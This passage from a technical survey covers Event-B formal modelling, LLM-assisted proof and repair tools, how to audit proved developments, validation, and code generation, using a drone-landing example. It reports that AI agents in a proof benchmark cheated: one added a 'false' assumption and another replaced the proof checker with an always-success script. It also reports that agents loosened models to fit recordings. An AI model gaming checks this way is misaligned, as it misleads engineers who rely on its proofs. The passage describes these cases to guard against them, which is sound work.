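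GPT-5 then writes each machine by filling in a template that follows Event-B's grammar, which prevents most syntax errors. The program compiles the machine and sends any remaining errors, such as undeclared variables, back to GPT-5 until the machine compiles.

Repair starts with ProB, which searches a bounded version of the machine for invariant violations. Rodin's provers then attempt the proof obligations. For each obligation they leave unproved, the program matches the state of the proof against seven categories of repair rules, which the team collected from its own experience of manual proof. GPT-5 receives the matching rules and chooses one small change, such as strengthening a guard, adding an invariant or supplying a value for a "for all" hypothesis. After each change to the model, Rodin replays all the proofs, so a proof that the change invalidated no longer counts. Of the steps that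 helped discharge an obligation, 38% changed only the model, 34% only the proof and 19% both. The rest gathered information, for example by running ProB again.

### The test

Wang and colleagues tested the program on 27 systems averaging 182 proof obligations each. They compared it with GPT-5 followed by Rodin's automatic provers, with the commercial coding agent Cursor, and with PAT-Agent, an earlier program that repairs models using only a model checker.

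| Method | Obligations discharged | Requirements covered | Requirements fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and automatic provers | 89.2% | 92.5% | 69.0% |
| Cursor | 90.1% | 89.3% | 68.9% |
| PAT-Agent | 95.6% | 92.1% | 75.8% |
| Event-B Agent | 97.9% | 97.1% | 93.8% |

A requirement is covered if it appears in the model without errors, and fulfilled if its related obligations are also discharged. Event-B Agent took 74 minutes per system on average, and 103 minutes for the complex ones.

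PAT-Agent's model of the search shows why a high discharge rate can mislead. The model stores two values, sets both to 3 at the start and never changes them, so the search can finish only if the minimum is 3. ProB found no fault, and a proof of FUN-1 would also succeed, because the search never finishes with a wrong answer.

### With and without refinement

A language model can develop the same system twice without remembering the first attempt, which makes a controlled test of abstraction practical. Wang and colleagues switched off refinement, the repair rules or both. They divided the systems into three groups of nine by number of requirements. The table gives the share of requirements fulfilled.

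| Variant | Simple | Medium | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 68.3% | 83.2% | 79.5% |
| Refinement only | 83.0% | 85.4% | 82.1% |
| Repair rules only | 95.8% | 88.6% | 75.5% |
| Both | 94.2% | 93.5% | 93.7% |

With the repair rules on, refinement made results slightly worse for the simple systems and 18 percentage points better for the complex ones. This fits the argument for abstraction, since a system with five requirements gains little from being built in stages.

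The scoring favors refinement, however. A requirement proved in an early machine counts as fulfilled in the final one, on the assumption that every later refinement is correct. Event-B Agent discharged all the refinement obligations for the simple systems and 96% for the medium ones, but only 82% for the complex ones. The gain from refinement was largest where the refinement proofs were least complete. The variant without refinement needs no such proofs, so some of the 18 points may come from the scoring. The groups are also small, so one system that goes from fulfilling half its requirements to fulfilling all of them moves its group's average by almost six points.

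Without the repair rules, refinement added only 2.6 points on the complex systems, and the program discharged just 47% of the refinement obligations. Abstraction seems to help much less when the steps between the machines can't be proved.

### What the scores leave out

On average, about four obligations per system stayed open, and about eight in the complex group. If even one of them is an invariant obligation that is false, the invariants are no longer guaranteed. Wang and colleagues don't report how many systems had every obligation discharged. If the open obligations are true, proving four by hand is still far less work than developing a model from scratch.

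The language models also labelled which part of each model expressed which requirement. If GPT-5 labelled M0's inv1, `on ∈ DRONE ⇸ PAD`, as expressing "no pad holds two drones", that requirement would count as fulfilled once Rodin proved inv1, although inv1 only prevents a drone from being on two pads.

One of the team's own examples has a milder form of this problem. GPT-5 first wrote FUN-1 as

`has_j = TRUE ⇒ f(j) = min(ran(f))`

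where `has_j` records that the search has returned an index. The well-definedness proof failed, because `j` might be outside the domain of `f`. The repaired invariant was

`has_j = TRUE ∧ j ∈ dom(f) ⇒ f(j) = min(ran(f))`

The proof now succeeds, but FUN-1 requires `j` to be in the domain, and the new invariant only assumes this. If the search returned an index outside the domain, the invariant would still be true. A repair that matched FUN-1 would put `j ∈ dom(f)` after the arrow. The model behaves correctly because its events do choose a valid index, but a later change that broke this would not violate the invariant.

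In another example, a proof failed because of a state with `i = 0`, which the search never reaches. GPT-5 added the guard `1 ≤ i` to the event. Adding `1 ≤ i` as an invariant would have required a proof that `i` is never 0. The guard requires no such proof and only prevents the event from occurring if `i` is 0.

Some repair rules let the language model add axioms, which Rodin accepts without proof. One rule applies when the goal is `x = y` and a hypothesis is `f(x) = f(y)`. If the drones' permits identified pads by radio code, the rule could add an axiom that no two pads have the same code. If two real pads shared a code, the proofs would no longer apply to the real fleet, and two drones could land on the same pad. ProB's search for contradictory axioms would not reveal this problem.

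The requirements also contained part of the model. FUN-4 specifies that, while `searching` is true, if `i ≠ n` and `f(i) < f(j)`, the system sets `j` to `i` and increments `i`, which is already an event apart from its notation. The team wrote these requirements documents by hand for the classic algorithms and real-world systems. The 74 minutes per system exclude this work, which was a substantial task at Bosch.

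Many of the systems are well-known examples collected by Abrial, so GPT-5 may have seen models of them in training. *ALIAS* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) tested for such recall in TLA+ by replacing the names in 111 published specifications with random ones. With answers graded by behavior, the new names made no difference to GPT-5's score and lowered Claude Opus 4.8's by about three points. This makes recall a less likely explanation, but GPT-5 had solved only 9% of the original tasks under the stricter grading by name, so its score had little room to fall.

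Newer models outperform the August 2025 version of GPT-5 that Wang and colleagues used. They would probably leave fewer proof obligations open, but better proving would not reveal that a requirement had lost half its meaning.

### Repairing a single fault

Carvalho, Kobayashi and Ishikawa, in *On Effectiveness of Formal Model Repair by Large Language Models* (2025), studied the narrower task of repairing a faulty model. They took three models from Abrial's textbook, including the cars on the bridge, and deleted one guard or action at a time, producing 353 faulty models. OpenAI's o3-mini received each model with the names of its failed proof obligations and suggested what to add or remove. It repaired 252 on the first attempt and a total of 295 (84%) when given up to two more attempts with feedback from Rodin.

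A repair counted as a success if Rodin discharged every obligation, even if it didn't restore the original meaning. The team warns that if the deleted action is `n := n + 1`, which counts a car entering, the language model may replace it with an action that lets `n` take any value up to the capacity. This preserves the capacity limit, but the event no longer describes one car entering.

Some failures had simpler causes. The language model sometimes added `ml_out_10 := FALSE` as an action when the event needed `ml_out_10 = FALSE` as a guard, or confused the variables `red` and `RED`. It also suggested new invariants too often, which led to failed proof obligations in other events.

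### Finding invariants for protocols

The strongest results for distributed protocols come from TLA+. In *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models*, Cao, Wei and colleagues (2026) first asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write whole inductive invariants and gave it any counterexamples they found. On a protocol that lets computers jointly commit or abort a transaction, the model made 44 attempts before running out of time. Each attempt combined 13 to 26 conditions, many of them correct, but a counterexample did not show which one was wrong.

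In their tool, IC3Syn, a model checker finds a state from which one step violates the safety property, then searches backwards for earlier states that lead to it. When it finds no more earlier states, the language model proposes conditions that exclude the state. In the drone model with the board, such a state is `on = {d1 ↦ p1}` with p1 still listed as free, and `free ∩ ran(on) = ∅` would exclude it. The tool discards any condition that a reachable state violates and keeps only those that pass an induction check. On the transaction protocol, this took two calls to the language model and less than three minutes.

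IC3Syn found invariants for all 29 protocols in the test, while Claude Opus 4.6 alone found them for 23. With the weaker Gemini 3 Flash, IC3Syn still solved 27, so the method mattered more than the choice of language model. IC3PO, an older tool that uses no language model, solved 26 and was often faster, but it needs protocols written in a restricted logic. The model checkers worked on small instances, but Cao and colleagues then proved in TLAPS that all 29 invariants hold for any number of participants. AI agents wrote most of those proofs.

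### Proofs about real systems

*Retrieval-Augmented TLAPS Proof Generation with Large Language Models* (January 2025) reported success only on properties of intermediate complexity. In *TLAPS-Bench*, Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked much stronger models to prove 70 properties of 12 specifications, including several of deployed systems, without hints about invariants. The set is deliberately hard, because the team removes tasks that become too easy. GPT-6.1 Sol proved 31 of the 70 properties in at least one of three attempts, including all 15 safety and liveness properties of a protocol that keeps processors' copies of memory consistent.

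Abstraction made a clear difference in one case, proving that a specification of the coordination service ZooKeeper allows only one leader in each period of leadership. GPT-5.6 Terra tracked queued messages and the state of synchronization, and failed after writing about 13,000 lines of proof. GPT-6 Astra succeeded by treating both recorded votes and acknowledgments in transit as claims of support for a leader, then showing that every step preserves these claims.

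No language model completed the only refinement task, which required proving that Wildfire, another memory protocol, implements the abstract rules for the Alpha processor's memory. Event-B engineers would normally divide such a refinement into many smaller ones, so the result does not show how the same language models would do on steps like the one from M0 to M1.

Some agents cheated. One added an assumption equivalent to "false", from which ZooKeeper's agreement property follows immediately, and another replaced the proof checker with a script that always reported success. Cheng and colleagues therefore keep the specification read-only, reject new assumptions and check each proof on a clean machine. An Event-B tool could similarly require a person to approve every new axiom in a context.

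Event-B's own tools are at an earlier stage. Engels and colleagues list "AI-guided proof" as future work for ProB's prover. *BARReL* (2026) sends proof obligations of the classic B method to the proof assistant Lean, where language models that write Lean proofs could attempt them.

### Whether stating the model becomes the harder part

In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, gives a correct statement as its first criterion. Experts had already vetted the statement as part of Lean's mathematical library, and two independent tools confirmed that the proof establishes exactly that statement. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also found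 that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. These checks let people trust the result without reading the 17 million lines.

An engineer's theorem about the drones depends on axioms, events and invariants that have to match a particular fleet, so its statement is neither short nor settled. Mistakes in such statements are common. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of a benchmark for verified code, flagged possible bugs in 80 of its 161 reference specifications. Cheng and colleagues found 46 problems in the specifications while preparing their tasks. The MongoDB specification, for example, wrongly allowed one transaction to read data as of two different times. Model checking had missed this because it used a configuration with only one router.

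Where code already exists, tools can compare the model with it. In *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote TLA+ models of 48 open-source systems and checked that the models could reproduce recorded runs of the code. The agents sometimes loosened a model until it fitted the recordings, so the tool also checks each model against invariants. It found 249 bugs, 200 of them through model checking, at a median cost of $57 per system. An Event-B model is usually written before the code, so there are no recordings to compare it with.

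Stating the model is therefore likely to take a growing share of the effort, although proof is far from solved, since Sol failed on 39 of the 70 properties. Rodin already checks some of what a language model might write, but not all of it:

| Change by the language model | What Rodin requires | What can go wrong unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| a supporting invariant | a proof for every event | nothing in the existing guarantees |
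| a rewritten requirement | a proof of the new version | it may guarantee less |
| a stronger guard | no new proof that the event can happen | the event may never happen |
| an axiom | only that the formula makes sense | it may be false of the real system |
| a new event | a proof that it leaves the old variables alone | it may do what those variables were meant to record |

The last row is the easiest to miss. Suppose a language model refined M0 by adding a variable `ground` and an event `touch_down`, which records a drone and its pad in `ground` without checking whether the pad is empty. The event leaves `on` unchanged, so it refines `skip`, and every refinement obligation is provable. M0's invariant still holds for `on`, but `ground` can contain two drones on one pad. An engineer who read only M0 would think the fleet was safe, so the engineer also has to read the contexts, the final machine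 and any gluing invariants that connect its variables to `on`. The machines in between and supporting invariants such as `parts` need less attention, because Rodin's proofs cover them.

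## Checking a finished development and producing code from it

If every proof obligation in the drone models is green, every formula Rodin generated follows from its hypotheses. Someone still has to check whether those hypotheses can all be true together, whether they fit the real fleet, and whether the formulas cover what the operators asked for. The axioms come early in the list of checks because a contradiction among them would also make the theorems in the later steps provable.

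| Step | Look at | Fault | How it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the status of every obligation | a proof step that somebody accepted without proof | Rodin lists it as "reviewed" |
| 2 | values for the sets and constants | contradictory axioms | ProB finds no values, or a prover proves `⊥` |
| 3 | a run that contains each event | a guard that is never true | the event is missing from ProB's coverage table |
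| 4 | deadlock and progress results | a system that gets stuck or goes round in circles | no theorem about the guards, no variant, or events still anticipated in the last machine |
| 5 | the requirements, one by one | a requirement that nobody modelled, or only a weaker version | no invariant, theorem or scenario to put beside it |
| 6 | axioms and guards about the surroundings | a proof that does not apply to the real hardware | nobody can say what makes the assumption true |

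### Reviewed obligations

Engineers can postpone part of a proof by marking it "reviewed". The Rodin Handbook's *The Proving Perspective* explains that the provers then ignore that part. A development with no pending obligations can therefore still contain reviewed ones that are unproved. To find them, engineers can use the button in Rodin's explorer that hides discharged obligations, which leaves only unproved ones on the screen. They can reopen a reviewed step by pruning the proof tree at that point.

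Rerunning the proofs in the current release of Rodin is also worthwhile, since bugs in earlier versions could cause false goals to be accepted as proved. *Code Generation for Event-B* (Rivera Zúñiga, 2014) describes EventB2Dafny, a tool that translates Rodin's proof obligations into Dafny so that Dafny's own provers can check them independently.

### Axioms that cannot all be true

Suppose a site had three pads, one for each of its three drones, and then closed one. Somebody updated the number of pads and forgot the rest:

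```
CONTEXT FLEET  EXTENDS C0
CONSTANTS  home
AXIOMS
  axm1:  finite(DRONE) ∧ card(DRONE) = 3
  axm2:  finite(PAD) ∧ card(PAD) = 2
  axm3:  home ∈ DRONE ↣ PAD
END
```

The last axiom gives every drone a home pad that it shares with no other drone. Any two of these axioms are compatible, but all three together are not.

In the faulty version of M0, where `land` does not check whether the pad is empty, the obligation `land/inv2/INV` reduced to the false goal `p ∉ ran(on)`. If M0 sees this context, that goal becomes provable, because the three drones have three different home pads and PAD has only two members, which gives 3 ≤ 2. Anything follows from a false statement, including `p ∉ ran(on)`. Rodin shows the obligation in green, as it would for a sound proof.

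Contradictory axioms can stay hidden because nothing in the model has to make them true. The initialisation must make all the invariants true, so its proof obligations would fail if the invariants contradicted each other.

An auditor has three ways to find the fault:

- Add the theorem `⊥` to the end of the context and run every prover. If one succeeds, the axioms are contradictory. If none does, the contradiction may simply be too hard to find.
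- Ask ProB for values that satisfy the axioms. There are only eight ways to assign three drones to two pads, and none gives each drone its own, so the search fails. A single success settles the matter the other way. For the context of M1, one drone and one pad are enough.
- Look at the hypotheses that each proof used, which Rodin records. A proof about landing that relies on `home` but not on inv2 deserves a closer look.

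When ProB can't handle the axioms, for instance because they describe real numbers, the engineer has to propose values and prove by hand that the values satisfy each axiom.

### A landing that never happens

Somebody who wants to be extra careful might add a guard to the `land` event of M1:

```
land  refines land
  any d, p where
    grd1:  d ∉ dom(on)
    grd3:  d ↦ p ∈ held
    grd4:  p ∈ free
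  then  on := on ∪ {d ↦ p}  end
```

Requiring the pad to be free prevents every landing, though it sounds reasonable. The set `free` contains the pads whose permits the controller still has, and by the invariant `parts` a pad is never in `free` while a drone holds its permit, so no drone can ever satisfy grd3 and grd4 together. All the obligations for `land` are still provable, as they would be with the guard `⊥`, and no pad ever holds two drones because no drone can land.

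With three pads, this machine stops after six events, having granted and delivered three permits. A deadlock-freeness theorem would have exposed the fault if the team had added one. If the machine also had `give_back`, the theorem would be provable, because drones could return permits and receive new ones forever without landing.

A more direct test is to look for one run that contains each event. For the original M1, the run `grant(d1, p1)`, `receive(d1, p1)`, `land(d1, p1)` shows that landing is possible. For the altered one, ProB's coverage table would list `land` as uncovered after a complete search. The auditor can then confirm the fault for every number of drones and pads by proving the theorem

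`∀d,p · d ↦ p ∈ held ⇒ p ∉ free`

The auditor also needs a separate liveness result about the last machine, because coverage doesn't show that each drone gets its turn.

### Scenarios and validation obligations

Comparing the model with the requirements is usually called validation, and it is a different kind of work from proof. Stromberg (2019), in *Tool Support for Validation of Formal System Models*, argues that whether a model mirrors the real system well enough is not a mathematical property, so the modeller has to justify it to the certification agency and others. Validation means checking that the engineers are building the right system, whereas verification means checking that they are building it correctly.

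Someone who animates the model in ProB can save the steps as a trace, with a condition to check after each one, and replay the trace whenever the model changes. Traces of forbidden behavior, which must fail when replayed, are also useful. For example, a trace in which a parked drone moves straight to another pad tests a rule that M0's invariants can't express, because the rule concerns a step rather than a state.

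After refinement, an old trace may no longer run. For example, a trace of M0 that begins with `land(d1, p1)` cannot run on M1, where the drone first needs a permit. Jan Gruteser and Michael Leuschel report in the *Proceedings of the 12th Rodin User and Developer Workshop, 2025* that ProB first tries to match each step exactly, then tries other parameter values or event names, and can skip a step whose event is unavailable. They added an interactive mode in which the user can insert the missing `grant` and `receive`. An auditor should check which steps a replay skipped, because a trace that finishes without its landing does not show that drones can land.

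Stock, Vu and colleagues (2022), in *IVOIRE*, organise these checks as validation obligations. Each one links a requirement to a model and to one or more tasks whose success would show that the model meets the requirement. They list 21 kinds of task, including proofs, trace replay, temporal model checking, coverage tables and a search for guards or invariants that have no effect. Nine of the 21 need a person to inspect a diagram or table. Two validation obligations for the drones could be:

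```
SAFE/M0:  PO(INITIALISATION/inv2/INV) ∧ PO(land/inv2/INV)
            ∧ PO(take_off/inv2/INV)
USE/M1:   TR(grant(d1,p1), receive(d1,p1), land(d1,p1))
```

`PO` stands for a proof and `TR` for the replay of a trace. With the impossible guard, SAFE would still hold but USE would fail. Rodin generates proof obligations from the model, but people have to write validation obligations themselves, so a requirement that everyone forgot has no validation obligation.

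### The arrival manager

The case study for the ABZ 2023 conference was an arrival manager, a program that schedules landings at an airport. It updates the landing sequence automatically, while an air traffic controller can move aircraft, put them on hold and block time slots with a mouse. Geleßus, Stock and colleagues modelled the system in Event-B in *Modeling and Analysis of a Safety-Critical Interactive System Through Validation Obligations*, and reported contradictions and ambiguities in the requirements. *Simulation and Code Generation for Validation and Verification of Formal B Models* (Vu, 2025) includes a longer account by the same team.

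The model consists of an abstract machine and ten refinements, the last of which describes every button and label as a set of pixels. Rodin generated 755 proof obligations. The provers discharged 606 automatically, and the team proved the other 149 by hand, 125 of them for the pixel model. The team also wrote 39 validation obligations.

The account lists seven problems with the requirements. Some surfaced when the team tried to write a validation obligation:

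- The document did not specify whether an automatic update may interrupt the controller. The team assumed that it may. After a discussion, the authors of the case study revised the document to give the controller priority.
- The document mentioned both a landing sequence and an arrival sequence. They turned out to be the same, and the authors corrected this too.
- It was unclear whether the screen keeps working when automatic updates stop.

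Other misunderstandings of the document appeared when a check failed. The team had written the invariant that no aircraft is ever in a blocked slot. ProB found a counterexample in which the controller blocks a slot that already has an aircraft in it. The team reread the document and found that it allows this but requires the next update to move the aircraft. Another check was based on the assumption that aircraft on hold leave the landing sequence, but a figure in the document showed them with landing times. Trying out a clickable prototype showed that the team's screen gave times in minutes from now, while the document's figure gave clock times.

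Only two of the seven led to corrections in the document, and some of the others were the team's own misreadings. Finding a misreading is just as useful, since it would otherwise have ended up in the product. But the team acknowledges that it could have found the ambiguities without validation obligations, and there was no comparison group. Glässer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorous State-Based Methods*, report that the teams participating in the case study received answers to almost a hundred questions, so writing any formal model of this system seems to have raised many questions.

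The study also shows what a fully proved development can lack. The last machine does not yet let the controller drag an aircraft to another slot. The refinement that introduces the timeout, after which the program must warn the controller, has no proof obligations. For one machine, the team measured event coverage and found that its traces missed the event for putting aircraft on hold, so they added a trace for it.

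One requirement forbids moving an aircraft into a blocked slot. The corrected invariant was too weak to express this, because it allows conflicts until the next update. The team therefore used ProB to explore a small version with two aircraft and group its states by whether any aircraft was in a blocked slot. No move led from a conflict-free state to one with a conflict. This grouping could miss a move that puts a second aircraft into a blocked slot while the first conflict is unresolved, so an auditor should also read the guard of the move event.

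The prototype updates every ten seconds and adds new aircraft at random. Controllers can use it to try out situations, but not to estimate how often they would occur, because the team chose the probabilities without using air traffic data.

### From the model to a program

A translator can produce a useful program only if the model's events use data that the component has. The engineer must also set any constants that the model leaves open, such as the number of pads.

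**EventB2Java** is a Rodin plug-in that translates machines into Java classes. It adds contracts in the Java Modeling Language (JML), which state what must be true before and after each method. Programmers can change the generated code and use JML tools to check that it still satisfies the contracts derived from the model. Rivera Zúñiga's thesis lists the Event-B notation that the tool supports and includes a soundness proof for the translation rules. The proof does not cover programming errors in the plug-in or in the Java classes that imitate Event-B's sets and relations. The thesis applies the tool to a social-event planner for Android phones and to Tokeneer, a system that controls entry to a secure area, and includes unit tests for Tokeneer.

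If an engineer translated M1 as a whole, the controller, the radio and the drones would all be in one Java program. To get separate programs, the engineer would split the model, translate the controller and the drones, and replace the Network machine with a real radio link. Nobody has proved that this link behaves like the Network machine.

**DistAlgo** is a Python-based language for distributed algorithms. In *Generating Distributed Programs from Event-B Models*, Cirstea, Grall and Méry (2020) translate Local Event-B, a restricted form of Event-B, into DistAlgo. The context must divide the processes into classes and define who can communicate with whom. Each event must be an internal step or the sending or receipt of a message, and may use only the local data of the process that performs it. Channels have a fixed form that records how many copies of each message a process has sent, how many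 are in transit and how many have arrived.

M1 comes close to this. `grant` and `take_off` each send a message, `receive` and `collect` each receive one, and `land` is internal. The engineer would have to replace `sent` and `back` with the standard channels, turn `held` and `on` into functions that give each drone its own data, and add a variable for the stage each process has reached.

Cirstea and colleagues leave proving their translation correct to future work. Some details also differ between the model and the program. In DistAlgo, an arriving message waits in a queue until the process reaches a point where it accepts messages, but Local Event-B does not model this wait separately. M1 tolerates the delay because its permits never expire. In M2 a permit may expire in the queue, but `land` compares the clock with the end of the lease, so the drone would not use the expired permit.

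**B2Visidia** generates Java from Event-B models of distributed algorithms. In *From Event-B specifications to programs for distributed algorithms*, Mosbah, Tounsi and Mery (2016) run the programs in Visidia, a tool for testing and visualising such algorithms. According to Cirstea and colleagues, Visidia represents an algorithm as rules that rewrite a graph, a form further from an ordinary program than DistAlgo code. This makes it better suited to experiments than to flying drones. Mosbah and colleagues describe the generated programs as correct, but users still have to trust the translator's implementation and Visidia.

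| Route | Model needed | Proof of the translation | Still to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EventB2Java | the notation that the tool supports | a soundness proof in the thesis | plug-in, Java library, radio link, manual changes |
| DistAlgo | Local Event-B | future work | translation, manual configuration, DistAlgo and Python |
| B2Visidia | a distributed algorithm with local rules | programs described as correct | translator, Visidia, the move to real hardware |

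Among other translators, Cirstea and colleagues mention EB2ALL, which produces C, C++ and Java but does not handle distributed algorithms, and Tasking Event-B, which produces Ada programs with several tasks. Atelier B generates Ada, C and C++ from classical B, provided the last model uses only a simple, executable part of the language.

All these programs have to choose an order where the model leaves it open, and a program that always checks d1's requests first may keep d2 waiting. Replaying the model's traces on the program and comparing the states after each step is an easy way to find translation errors. Engineers can also record the program's events and replay them on the model. A step that the model does not allow points to a mistake in the program, the model or the recording.

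### Checking assumptions while the system runs

Even a perfect translation leaves the assumptions about the surroundings. Some of these can be checked in operation, and the system can then fall back on something safe. For M2, the main ones are:

| Assumption | Place in M2 | Check in operation | Safe response |
|---|---|---|---|
| no drone's clock is more than `lag` behind | invariant `sync` | the drone compares clocks before landing | do not land |
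| a pad that looks empty is empty | grd3 of `reclaim` | a second sensor | keep the pad reserved |
| nobody forges permits | no event creates false ones | a digital signature | ignore the permit |
| a drone touches down before its lease ends | `land` is a single step | compare the time left with the longest possible descent | do not start the descent |

The drone has to do the clock check. If the controller needed a recent message from a drone before taking back its pad, it could never take back a silent drone's pad, which is what leases were introduced to allow.

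The drone can check that its clock is not too far behind the controller's with one exchange of messages. It notes its own time and asks the controller for the time. Suppose the drone's clock read 96 when it asked, and the answer is 97.5. The controller wrote its answer after the drone asked, so the drone's clock read at least 96 at that moment and was at most 1.5 seconds behind. With a `lag` of 2 seconds, the drone may land. If the answer is 99, the drone's clock could be 3 seconds behind, or the radio could just be slow. The drone can't tell which, so it asks again instead of landing.

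This check doesn't remove the assumption entirely. In the first case, the drone's clock must still not lose more than half a second between the exchange and the touchdown, but that is much easier to guarantee than accuracy over the whole flight. In the model, the check becomes another guard of `land`, and the engineer should repeat step 3 of the audit to make sure drones can still land.

Progress is harder to monitor, because a late message may still arrive. A timer can only alert an operator after an unusually long silence.

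A formal model can itself serve as the monitor, as Vu describes for the learned driving agents in the highway simulator. Each second, a B model is updated with the current traffic, and ProB works out which of the agent's five actions have true guards. The agent must choose one of these, so at least one guard must always be true. The monitor's reliability depends on the quality of the sensor data and the guards, and a real vehicle would also need ProB to answer in time.

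### What a certifier will ask for

There is little evidence on how safety standards treat Event-B. Siemens's experience in DEPLOY suggests that a certifier would want Rodin and its plug-ins validated. A code generator may need validating too, since an error in it could produce code that lacks the properties proved of the model. A team that plans to use Event-B proofs as safety evidence should therefore agree with the certifier beforehand which tools need validating and which tests the finished program will still need.
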